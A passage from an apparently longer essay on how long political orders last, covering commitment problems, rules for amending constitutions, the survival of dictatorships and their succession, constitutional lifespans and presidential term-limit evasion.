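The closest equivalent to the machine in government is an agency working to a target. The comparison fits a householder bricking up windows less well, because he pursues his own ends and treats the rule as an obstacle. In both cases, though, the outcome depends on whether lawmakers can revise the rule faster than other people can exploit it. A constitution that takes ten years to amend may be far past the midpoint before anyone can act, but one that officials can amend in a week gives little protection against them.

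### A promise the ruler will break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why even a wise ruler who wants only what the public wants can get bad results by deciding each case as it comes. People act on what they expect the ruler to do later, and they can work out that he will do whatever seems best when the time comes.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose 100 families are thinking of building there (the numbers are invented). Living by the river is worth 1 more to each family than living elsewhere, but without levees floods would cost each family 5. Levees for the whole plain would cost taxpayers across the country 300. The ruler announces that he will never build levees.

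| | Ruler keeps his promise | Ruler builds levees |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds houses | 0 | No reason to |
| All 100 families build | 100 − 500 = −400 | 100 − 300 = −200 |

If the families believed him, each would lose 4 by building, so they would not build and the country would get 0, its best result. But they can see that once the houses are there, the ruler will prefer −200 to −400. So they build, he breaks his promise, and the country loses 200. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented the loss if the ruler couldn't waive it.

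This trouble arises even though the ruler in the story isn't greedy. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls it surprising that it arises even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott give other cases. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from cancelling its patent, but inventors who expect that will invent less. If everyone expects a government to use a burst of inflation to reduce unemployment, prices rise but unemployment doesn't fall.

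A long-lived ruler can partly escape this problem by building a reputation. If he lets the first flood plain flood, he loses 200 more than he had to, but families elsewhere may believe him afterwards, saving 200 on every later flood plain. If they do, and a new flood plain comes up each year, letting them flood is worthwhile whenever he values next year's result at more than half of this year's. This works only if people are watching and he expects to rule for long enough. An ageing king has less to gain from a reputation, so people have good reason to doubt his word in his last years.

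Kydland and Prescott suggest that a majority might rationally choose a constitution that limits its own power. For example, if workers control the government but can't seize the property of the rich, the rich will save and invest more, and wages will rise. Kydland and Prescott want policy rules simple enough that everyone notices a breach, and they suggest a two-year delay before changes take effect. They make an exception for emergencies, so someone still has to decide what counts as one, as Schmitt would have pointed out.

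### Rules for changing the rules

A rule holds a ruler to his promise only if he can't easily repeal it, so the procedure for amendment matters. That procedure is usually part of the text, which creates a puzzle when people use it to change the procedure itself. Suppose the rules of a club can change only by a two-thirds vote, and two-thirds of the members vote that a simple majority will be enough in future. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it, because the old rule allowed changes only by a two-thirds vote. In 1969 the Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that a rule can't be the valid source of another rule that contradicts it. He concluded that an unwritten rule must underlie the text, requiring people to obey the present amending authority until it names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

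The American philosopher Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), took the contradiction seriously but thought that law could live with it, because legal systems amend their amendment clauses and people accept the result. Hart's discussion of the British Parliament in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* supports a similar view. He compares an all-powerful God who can never reduce his own powers with one who can permanently give up his omnipotence. A parliament could be all-powerful in either sense, depending on what the country's officials accept. The British accept that Parliament can't protect its laws from repeal by a later Parliament.

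Hart also describes a way round this limit. Parliament might set a minimum wage for engineers and provide that no later bill on engineers' pay becomes law without their union's consent. Parliament could still formally legislate on any subject, but the wage would be almost as safe as if Parliament had fixed it permanently. When Hart wrote, it was unsettled whether the courts would uphold such a provision. He thought that judges who settle such questions may gain the authority to do so only afterwards, if everyone accepts their answer.

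South Africa shows how a special amendment procedure can fail. Its founding act of 1909 required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together to remove the voting rights of non-white men in the Cape. In the 1950s the government wanted to take Coloured voters off the common roll but lacked the votes. Following the wording of the act at every step, it enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled it with supporters, and got its two-thirds in 1956. The highest court upheld the change.

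Drafters sometimes go further and forbid any amendment of certain provisions. Germany's Basic Law does this for human dignity and for the basic principles of democracy and federalism, though its last article allows the German people to replace the whole document. If the ban on amendment can itself be amended, a majority can repeal the ban first and the protected clause afterwards. Even if it can't, opponents can still ask judges to set the clause aside. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and made the limit unamendable. In 2015 the Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

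In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules. In their model, a rule is the number of votes needed to pass a change. Voters differ in how often they expect to favour change, and those who expect to favour it less often than others prefer a higher number. A rule is self-stable if no alternative has enough support to replace it in a vote held under the existing rule.

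Some societies have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three of them expect to favour change half the time and would like change to require two votes. The fourth expects to favour it three times in eight and would like the number to be three, and the fifth, at three times in sixteen, would like it to be four. Under a two-vote rule, the fourth and fifth voters can raise the number to three, but the other three can then lower it back to two. The society can alternate between the two rules for ever. It can't settle on one, four or five either, because enough voters would want to change those rules too.

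Setting a stricter requirement for amendments can solve the problem. If three votes pass a law but all five voters must agree to change that requirement, it stays at three, because the first three voters want to lower it and the fifth wants to raise it. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for laws with unanimity for amendments is self-stable in every society. The more familiar combination, a simple majority for laws and two-thirds for amendments, can fail. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 voters almost always favour change, and those 11 are enough to lower the number of votes needed to pass a law. Making amendments easier to pass than laws is worse. California once required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour, which wouldn't have been enough to pass a bond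 even under the new rule.

Requiring unanimity to amend a text makes it very stable, but it also makes loopholes nearly permanent, because anyone who profits from a loophole can block the amendment that would close it. So unanimity, the safest amendment rule in Barbera and Jackson's model, would be among the worst for an order that has to keep revising its targets. Their model also leaves out what the laws are about and assumes that the voters stay the same. Any self-stable rule other than unanimity may stop being self-stable when a new generation has different views.

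Barbera and Jackson also mention a result by Semih Koray (2000), who asked which methods of making group decisions would always choose themselves if a society used them to pick a method. If people's preferences can vary widely enough, only dictatorship does, since a dictator who wants to stay in power needs no one else's vote. Rules do better in Barbera and Jackson's model because a rule stays in place unless a rival defeats it, which favours the existing rule.

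### Why a disliked constitution can survive

People may keep a constitution that hardly anyone likes for fear of what would follow its reform. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, each political arrangement gives certain groups the power to replace it with another, and these groups consider what later changes would follow before they act.

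In one of their examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy and could share power with the middle class in a constitutional monarchy. Both groups would be better off after the reform, but the middle class would then have enough power to move to full democracy, which the elite likes least. Invented yearly payoffs illustrate the reasoning.

| | Elite | Middle class |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | 5 | 2 |
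| Constitutional monarchy | 8 | 6 |
| Democracy | 3 | 8 |

If the elite replaces absolute monarchy with constitutional monarchy, it gets 8 for a year and then 3 every year after the middle class brings in democracy. If it does nothing, it gets 5 every year. Suppose the elite values next year's income at a fraction *d* of this year's. It then gains from reform only if *d* is below 0.6. A patient elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy, even though everyone would prefer a constitutional one, because the constitutional monarchy wouldn't last.

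The middle class would gladly promise to stop at constitutional monarchy, since 6 is better than 2. The elite won't believe the promise, for the same reason that the families on the flood plain didn't believe the ruler. If the middle class could bind itself to that promise, the old order would end at once. Here the lack of a reliable promise keeps the old order in place, and it lasts longer when its rulers care more about the future.

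Written constitutions can survive in the same way. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, two-thirds of the states can call for a convention to propose amendments. Groups on both the left and the right have opposed calling one, even for changes some of them support, because they fear the delegates would go on to rewrite much of the rest of the Constitution.

An order that rests on such fears can end suddenly. If the elite came to believe that democracy would leave it with 5 a year or more, it would reform immediately. The preceding fifty years of calm would have given no warning, and anyone estimating the hazard rate from them would have put it far too low.

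## How long single rulers and their regimes have lasted

Enough dictatorships have ended since the Second World War for researchers to estimate how often they end and why. None governed the whole world, and some fell to invasion or the loss of a foreign patron, which could not happen to a singleton. But most dictators who fell lost power to people inside their own country, and a singleton's ruler could only be overthrown from within.

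### Leaders, regimes and spells of dictatorship

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the basic rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policies. One regime can therefore have several leaders. Reza Shah and his son ruled Iran under the same regime, which the 1979 revolution replaced with one led by the clergy. Bolivia had three regimes between 1964 and 1979, although serving or former officers governed for nearly all of that time. Power passed from an alliance of officers and civilian groups to a junta of senior commanders, and then to a former colonel and his backers.

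On this definition, any regime that outlives its ruler has a rule that people still follow after he is gone, even if it is only that the next leader comes from the same family. The post-war record can therefore show how much longer one-man rule lasts with such a rule than without one, but it doesn't allow a comparison between rulers alone and rules alone.

The average dictator lost power after about seven years, while the median regime lasted 14. A spell of dictatorship ends only when a country becomes democratic, so it continues when one dictatorial regime replaces another, as when General Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president Milton Obote in 1971. The median spell lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on whose definition of democracy Geddes and colleagues used. Only about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another dictatorship.

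Geddes and colleagues also sort regimes by whether a ruling party, a royal family, the officer corps or one man controls policy, the security forces and the choice of leader. They call a regime personalist if neither a party nor an army can restrain the man in control. Monarchies were the most durable. A monarch had about a 5% chance of losing power in a given year, and the monarchy itself had about a 2% chance of ending. If that 2% stayed constant, half of all monarchies would last at least 35 years. Military leaders had a 16% to 20% chance of losing power each year, and military regimes had about a 13% chance of ending. In personalist regimes the two rates were similar, because the regime usually ended when its leader lost power. The median military or personalist regime lasted eight years. Party regimes and monarchies lasted roughly as long as an entire uninterrupted period of dictatorship.

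One-man rule has lasted much longer with a party or a family behind it than without one. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the party or the family. The dataset has only 19 monarchies, 12 of which collapsed, and those that survived the first post-war decades were presumably the sturdier ones. Personal rule may also arise mostly where parties and armies are already weak, and such places might be unstable whoever ruled them. Party regimes depended on foreign help too, and their number fell by about half when the Cold War ended and the superpowers stopped supporting their allies.

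### Who brings dictators down

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 post-war dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%) in coups. Popular uprisings overthrew 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16 (about 5%). A world without foreign powers would therefore have directly prevented very few of these removals.

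Svolik's count leaves out dictators who died naturally or left as their constitutions required, so the share of all dictators who fell to insiders is smaller than 68%. As a measure of capture, the count is both too broad and too narrow. It includes officers who seize power but then hold elections and return to barracks, which is hardly using the office for their own ends. It misses advisers who capture the ruler and leave him in place, because no list of coups would include them.

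The longer a ruler stays in power, the less likely insiders are to remove him. Svolik argues that a dictator who has lasted has usually gathered so much power that his inner circle no longer dares to move against him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, found the same pattern among non-monarchical dictators who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019 and had ruled for at least twenty years. Among those whose rule ended, 31% died in office, revolts drove out 24%, and coups removed only 10%. In the Soviet Union, colleagues pushed out Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Nikita Khrushchev after nine, while Joseph Stalin died in office after 26 years and Leonid Brezhnev after 18.

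Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that long-serving rulers surround themselves with people who tell them what they want to hear, lose touch with the public and make mistakes. Protest usually needs help from inside the regime to succeed, though. Senior figures had begun to defect before long-serving rulers fell. When such rulers died in office, the elite had agreed on using repression to keep them in power.

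Personal rulers also have good reason to hold on to power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders who lost power went into exile, were jailed or were killed, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes. A party that stays in power can protect a retired leader. A personalist ruler who negotiates his departure has only his successors' promise of safety, which they may have strong reason to break once he has given up his guards. Force of some kind ended more than 80% of personalist regimes.

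### When the ruler dies in office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) examines what happened to regimes after the deaths of all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), compares these cases with every other way dictators left power.

| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left another way |
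|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year he left | 6% | 32% |
| His average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |

The gap between 87% and 43% doesn't mean that a natural death is good for a regime, because the other exits include coups and revolts, whose leaders often meant to destroy it. The regimes in the first column were also stronger to begin with. *When Dictators Die*, quoted in *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), points out that a ruler who dies in office leaves behind people who supported the existing arrangement and the privileges it gave them. Those who wanted him gone had failed to remove him or never tried.

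A fairer comparison would be with similar regimes whose rulers stayed alive. A median life of 14 years implies that an ordinary regime has about a 5% chance of ending in a given year. Of the regimes in the first column, 13% had ended by the following year, and about 3.4% a year ended after that until the fifth. A natural death therefore seems to bring a brief period of higher risk, followed by a period of lower risk. The handover probably raises the risk by more than the difference between 5% and 13%, because regimes whose rulers keep power until death would otherwise have been safer than average.

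*Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, a general article by the same two researchers on the website Madan, gives a higher figure. It reports that the regime persisted in 92% of cases, again out of 79 deaths, though the period runs to 2014. That means about six regimes collapsed, compared with about ten under the 87% figure. The article sets no time limit on the 92%, so it probably counts only regimes that fell at once as collapses, while the 87% figure also counts those that fell by the following year. The researchers may also have reclassified a few cases between the two articles. Regimes usually survive on either figure, but the 87% is the better one to use because it has a stated time limit.

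The averages combine very different kinds of dictatorship. Highly personalized regimes, with neither a strong party nor a strong military, collapsed after 22% of deaths, and regimes with such institutions after 6%. If those rates held over ten successive deaths, or 160 years at 16 years per reign, about 8% of the personalized regimes would survive and about 54% of the others. Still, personalized regimes survived nearly four in five deaths. Hart was right that a habit of obeying one man doesn't transfer to the next, but a dead ruler's officials have a strong motive to agree on a successor quickly, since they could all lose their positions in a fight.

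Regimes that survive a ruler's death don't always follow the written procedure for succession. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave interim power to the chairman of the Senate. Power went instead to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the regime continued without trouble. When Sékou Touré of Guinea died in 1984, officers seized power before the ruling party had settled on a successor, then dissolved the party and the National Assembly and abolished the constitution. In both countries, whether those in power agreed on a successor mattered more than the written rules.

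### Heirs

A dictator who names a successor gives discontented officials someone to support, and gives the successor a reason to take power early. If he names nobody, his officials have to fear a struggle after his death, and some may prefer to start it sooner. Most dictators name nobody, but Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan chose a successor. In 2019, after 29 years in office, he handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and kept much of his influence as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, Tokayev used a wave of protests to force him out of that post.

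The economist Gordon Tullock thought that hereditary succession reduced both fights over who would rule next and the risk that an heir would seize power early. Officials know in advance who comes next, and a ruler's son is usually young enough to wait, while a brother close to the king's age has less time. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested this idea in *Delivering Stability* (2014), using 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some of these states elected their kings, some passed the crown to a brother, and a growing number adopted primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. Kings under primogeniture were much less likely to lose their thrones than kings under the other two systems. The rule protected kings during their reigns as well as at succession, because nobles had less to gain from moving against a king before he died.

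Part of the effect may be reverse causation, since a king had to be fairly secure already to impose a rule that disappointed his brothers. Primogeniture also doesn't guarantee a capable heir. Henry VI became king of England at nine months old, and his incapacity as an adult helped start the Wars of the Roses.

Modern dictators have been more successful at handing power to a son when they took power before their party existed. Outside the monarchies, 22 post-war dictatorships faced a real possibility of hereditary succession. In seven of them the ruler came to power before his party existed. Five of those seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 the party existed before the ruler took power, and only three sons succeeded. Elites with an established way of choosing leaders mostly kept to it, and trying to bypass it can be dangerous for a ruler. Many observers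 think Hosni Mubarak's plan to pass Egypt to his son Gamal helped to turn the elite against him before the revolution of 2011. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

A term limit is also a rule of succession, because it fixes when the ruler must leave. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite a finding by the political scientist Kristin McKie that about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get round the limit, and that about half of those failed. So roughly one in six stayed on. But of 13 dictators who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, 12 ruled for at least another decade or died in office.

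### The same regime under a different person

A regime can survive its ruler's death and still change its policies. Mao Zedong's party still governed China after he died in 1976, but within a few years Deng Xiaoping was moving the country towards a market economy.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether a country's economic growth depends on who leads it. Comparing growth before and after a change of leader is usually misleading, because slumps cause coups and lost elections. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They tested whether growth shifted after each death by more than the country's ordinary ups and downs would explain. It did under autocrats, especially those with no party or legislature to restrain them, but they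 found no clear effect in democracies.

Growth shifted in both directions, since some of the rulers who died had been good for growth and others bad. Growth is a crude proxy for values, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dictatorship's institutions steer it no matter who is in charge. The features that make a regime rely more on a ruler's decisions than on fixed rules also make its results depend more on who the ruler is.

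Jones and Olken's later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compares successful assassinations with failed attempts. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be much alike. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Some regimes evidently depended on their ruler's survival. The result is consistent with the calm that follows most natural deaths, because rulers who are targets of assassination are less likely to have a contented elite around them.

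New rulers don't always get their way. After Bashar al-Assad succeeded his father in Syria in 2000, he released political prisoners and loosened controls on the press, but influential figures from his father's time blocked much of what he tried. The regime kept its character and lasted until rebels overthrew it in 2024. Still, repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving dictator leaves, and it eases most after a personalist one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that this may only be a return to normal, since such rulers become more repressive towards the end of their rule.

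The economist Bryan Caplan, drawing on cases like Mao's, argues in a 2005 Econlib essay that "succession is the key to longevity" for totalitarian states, which try to control the whole of life. To last, such a state needs new leaders who believe in it as firmly as the old ones did. He thinks this is difficult while freer countries exist, because future leaders see them and lose faith. Under a singleton there would be no freer countries, which would remove one of the main reasons for successors to doubt. But Jones and Olken's results don't depend on successors losing faith, since two equally sincere believers can still run a country very differently.

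### If rulers did not age

Even if one-man rule changes course at succession, stopping rulers from aging might not delay that change by much. A statistical model by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, suggests that authoritarian leaders who didn't age would stay in power only four years longer on average than the twelve or so they manage now. Sandberg used data on political leaders to estimate how much a leader's age adds to his yearly risk of losing power, then removed that part of the risk. He described the model in a podcast episode, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), while disagreeing with Caplan's estimate, reported in the same episode, that Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia if his attempts to extend his life had succeeded. The four-year figure is a rough guide, since Sandberg was speaking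 in conversation and called the model a little one.

An average of 16 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 6% a year. At that rate, Stalin would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting the 65 years from his death in 1953 to the podcast. Caplan's estimate of 80% implies a constant risk of about 0.34% a year, about one-eighteenth as high.

Sandberg's average includes the many dictators who fall in their first few years, a stage Stalin had long passed. Records of rulers more like him give an intermediate estimate. Personalist leaders who were at least 65 and had already ruled for twenty years averaged 36 years in power in total, and half of them died in office. If death from old age accounts for half of their risk of losing power, removing it would double their average remaining rule from 16 years to 32. A ruler with those odds would have about a 13% chance of lasting another 65 years.

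Agelessness would also change how other people behave. Sandberg observes that the would-be dictators around a ruler may eventually tire of waiting. Many ambitious officials can be patient now because the ruler will die. If he won't, a coup is the only way to the top, even for an heir. That would raise the risk of a coup. But old age also makes rulers vulnerable before it kills them, and an ageless ruler would escape that. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He asks whether medicine or better methods of holding on to power explain the rise. If better methods do, older data understate how long an ageless ruler would last.

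An average is a poor guide to a singleton, because there would be only one, and its ruler would have gained power by defeating everybody else. At Caplan's rate, a ruler would last about 290 years on average. If one dictator in seventy became that secure by ceasing to age, he alone would raise the average for all seventy by about four years, which is the whole gain Sandberg finds. Caplan could therefore be right about Stalin while Sandberg is right about dictators in general. Data on mortal rulers can't show how many dictators would become that secure, since hardly any mortal ruler has held power for more than fifty years.

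## How long written constitutions have lasted

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) estimates that half of all national constitutions last no more than 18 years. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tried to list every written constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792 constitutional systems. Countries had replaced 518 of these and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force.

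In this count, a constitution's life begins when a country adopts it and ends when the country replaces or formally suspends it. However much politicians change the text, it remains the same constitution if they follow its amendment procedure and becomes a new one if they ignore it. The American constitution of 1787 counts as new because the delegates in Philadelphia, who were supposed to revise the Articles of Confederation, ignored the rules for doing so.

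Written constitutions have lasted 17 years on average. About 7% lasted less than two years, and 19% were expected to last at least fifty. Constitutions typically lasted 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. Those adopted up to the First World War lasted 21 years on average, and later ones only 12. Sweden kept one for 165 years before replacing it in 1974.

The same researchers have published different figures. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), an early draft of the paper, counted 736 constitutions and gave a mean lifespan of 14.9 years and a median of eight. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, their 2009 book, reports that half last more than nineteen years. One reason the figures differ is that the list grew, reaching 960 entries by 2011, including very small states. The other is probably the treatment of constitutions still in force. If a constitution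 adopted in 1998 counts as lasting seven years because the data stop in 2005, the median comes out too low. The estimates of 18 and 19 years allow for such constitutions lasting beyond the end of the data, so they are the better ones to use.

These figures imply that the risk of a constitution ending falls only slowly with age. Half of all constitutions end within 18 years, which implies an average risk of 3.9% a year. The share surviving then drops from 50% to 19% over the next 32 years, which implies 3.0% a year. Under the schedule that gave an order some chance of lasting forever, the risk would have fallen by more than half in that time. Even the small fall may only mean that the weakest constitutions fail first. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk peaked at around ten years and again at around 35, and stayed fairly high until nearly fifty.

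### When a president meets a limit

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a decision by the country's leader. A leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids, such as staying for another term, can obey the constitution, retrofit it or bypass it. Retrofitting means amending the text or getting a court to reinterpret it. Bypassing means replacing or suspending the constitution, and only this ends it. Other people then decide whether to tolerate the leader's choice or punish it, much as the two groups do in Weingast's game.

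Suppose a president values another term at 10, but amending or replacing the constitution would require favours, provoke protests and risk a revolt. The values given to these drawbacks are invented.

| | Amending costs 3 | Amending costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing costs 8 | He amends and gains 7 | He replaces and gains 2 |
| Replacing costs 12 | He amends and gains 7 | He obeys |

A strict amendment procedure makes a ruler obey the constitution only if replacing the whole document is also difficult. If replacement is easy, a ruler who can't amend the constitution has a reason to replace it. A war or an economic collapse can make replacement easier, because frightened people put up with more.

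Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another that gave him more power and more time in office. Hardly anyone was ready to defend a three-year-old constitution. Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela also had new constitutions written, in 1993 and 1999, after opponents in the legislature made amendment impossible.

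Presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia each obtained a constitutional amendment that let him run for a second consecutive term. Brazil's constitution of 1988 made this fairly easy, because an amendment needs only three-fifths of the legislators in two successive votes. Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina both left after their second terms, though Menem tried for a third.

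Elkins and colleagues cite Mexico, whose 1917 constitution allows a president one term, as an example of leaders obeying a constitution. They say no president has broken the limit, and attribute this to Mexicans' great respect for the document. But in 1927 Mexico amended the constitution so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could return to office. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and Mexico restored the full ban in 1933. Every president since then has left on time.

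### Why flexible constitutions last longer

Ease of amendment affected how long constitutions lasted more than almost anything else in the study. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend. Assuming a constant yearly risk of ending, that risk is 0.7% for the easily amended constitution and 4.1% for the other, which gives half-lives of 97 and 17 years.

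Elkins and colleagues scored each constitution on its amendment procedure rather than its number of amendments, because the turmoil that produces amendments may also produce new constitutions. To calculate the scores, they estimated how much each part of a procedure, such as the required majority, affects how often amendments happen. "Easy" and "hard" mean one standard deviation above and below the average score, with everything else equal.

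However, countries don't choose their amendment procedures at random. Factions that trust one another may be more willing to accept an easy procedure and less likely to abandon the constitution. The figures are also less precise than they look. Elkins and colleagues filled gaps in the data with averages, and their margins of error leave out the uncertainty in their estimates of how easy each constitution is to amend.

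Barbera and Jackson's model implies that requiring unanimity for amendments is safest, which this result contradicts. Voters in the model can change a rule only through the existing procedure, but Vargas could ignore that procedure, and the record suggests that many other leaders could too.

Constitutions that gave a court the power of judicial review were 43% less likely to end in any given year. Elkins and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that judges can adapt an old text to new conditions. Courts might also prolong a constitution by stopping leaders who break it. The data can't separate these explanations because they record only whether the text provides for review, not what judges did.

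Longer and more detailed constitutions also lasted longer, although Elkins and colleagues had expected detailed texts to go out of date sooner. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), a chapter of their book, includes detail in their theory of what makes a constitution last, along with flexibility and an inclusive drafting process. The theory may be right, but it needs testing on other data because they revised it to fit a surprising result.

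The United States constitution is weak on all three counts but has lasted more than two centuries. The chapter compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who ate chocolate, drank port, smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122. One exception doesn't refute a statistical pattern, and it is a poor model for anyone who wants a long-lived constitution. But the founders of a single world order couldn't tell from a pattern across hundreds of countries whether theirs would be an exception.

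Some of the other dangers would disappear in a singleton. Defeat in war raised the risk of losing a constitution by about half, and each new constitution in a neighbouring country raised it by 12%. Coups, which roughly doubled the risk, would remain possible.

### Surviving by changing

A constitution that lasts because people can easily change it may still keep most of its original content. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features. The correlation between the old and new texts was 0.98 after a year in which a country passed amendments and 0.53 after a replacement, where 1 would be a perfect match. If these correlations simply multiplied, which is a crude assumption, a constitution would need about thirty rounds of amendment to change as much as it does in one replacement. Few have had that many, as the dataset contains about two amendments for each constitution.

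Most amended constitutions therefore keep most of their content. However, this measure treats all 92 features as equally important. An amendment that lets a president rule for life might change only one of them, but would matter more than changes to twenty others.

Chile's constitution of 1980 has outlasted the rule of General Augusto Pinochet, who seized power in 1973 and commissioned it to put his authoritarian system into law. It also committed him to a plebiscite on whether he should continue as president. He lost the vote in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990. Elected governments kept his constitution and amended it, but until a major set of amendments in 2005, unelected senators sat in the upper house and presidents could not freely dismiss the heads of the armed forces. After mass protests in 2019, Chileans voted by nearly four to one to write a new constitution, but they rejected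 one draft in 2022 and another in 2023.

Some parts of Pinochet's order lasted longer than others. His rule ended 17 years after the coup and the military's special powers ended 32 years after it, but his constitution was still in force more than forty years after he issued it. By then it had become the constitution of a democracy, which he had not intended.

Japan, unlike Chile, has kept its constitution without ever amending it. Most accounts treat it as the work of the American occupation after the Second World War, but Law (2013) notes in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* that it was still in place more than six decades after the occupation ended. Article 9 says that the country will never maintain land, sea or air forces, but Japan has had its Self-Defense Forces since 1954. In 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted the article again so that these forces could help defend an ally under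 attack. A count of lifespans doesn't distinguish Japan's changes in interpretation from Chile's changes to its text, because both constitutions have survived.

### Getting round term limits

Presidential term limits offer a clear test of whether leaders obey a written rule, because anyone can count the years. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) looked at 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 when a president's last permitted term ran out. On 60 of these occasions, about a quarter, somebody made a serious attempt to get round the limit, nearly always for the sitting president's benefit, though the figure in the essay's summary is a third.

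| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 24 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have the limit reinterpreted, usually by a court | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor and control him | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the limit. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a breach would be so obvious. China's government routinely violates the constitution's clause on free speech and has never amended it. But when Xi Jinping wanted more than two terms as president, his party amended the constitution in 2018 to remove the limit. The clear rule made even a very powerful ruler go through the amendment procedure, though it did not stop him.

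In less secure regimes, a required procedure can matter a great deal. An amendment takes time and happens in public, so opponents can organise against it. Most failed amendments were defeated by popular resistance. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament building on the day it was due to vote, and the president fled. Colombia's constitutional court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, but Versteeg and colleagues found no other court that had stopped an attempt to evade term limits. Niger's court tried to stop one and failed. Courts helped in 30% of the successful evasions, which makes it harder to believe that judicial review prolongs constitutions mainly by restraining leaders.

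*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) extends the record back to 1875. Of 352 leaders who reached the end of their permitted time, 89 tried to stay and 71 succeeded. Of the 160 who had taken office in a democracy, 15 overstayed, compared with 56 of the other 192. Successfully defending a limit once may also make it easier to defend again. In Costa Rica, mass protests stopped a president from overstaying in 1889, and only one leader has overstayed since, through an amendment.

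Leaders' methods of removing limits seem to have changed over time. In the longer record, 29 of the 89 attempts involved replacing the constitution, compared with 5 of 60 since 2000. The two studies sort their cases differently, and the earlier one could not detect court rulings that removed a limit. But if leaders now prefer to change existing constitutions rather than replace them, constitutions may last longer without restraining leaders any more than before.

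Recent cases follow the same patterns. In El Salvador, judges installed by President Nayib Bukele's allies ruled in 2021 that he could run for immediate re-election, despite a constitutional ban. In January 2025 his party made the constitution easier to amend, and in July it used the new procedure to abolish presidential term limits. Togo adopted a new constitution that moved power from the president to a head of government with no term limit, and President Faure Gnassingbé took the new post in May 2025. In 2022 the Central African Republic's constitutional court blocked President Faustin-Archange Touadéra's plan to write a new constitution. He removed the court's president, and voters approved his constitution in a 2023 referendum. He then won a third term in an election whose results were announced in January 2026.

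Bolivia's constitutional court has ruled both for and against term limits under the same constitutional text. In 2017 it abolished them, which benefited President Evo Morales. At the end of 2023, when Morales was out of office and had quarrelled with the government, it restored them, and he was not on the ballot in 2025.

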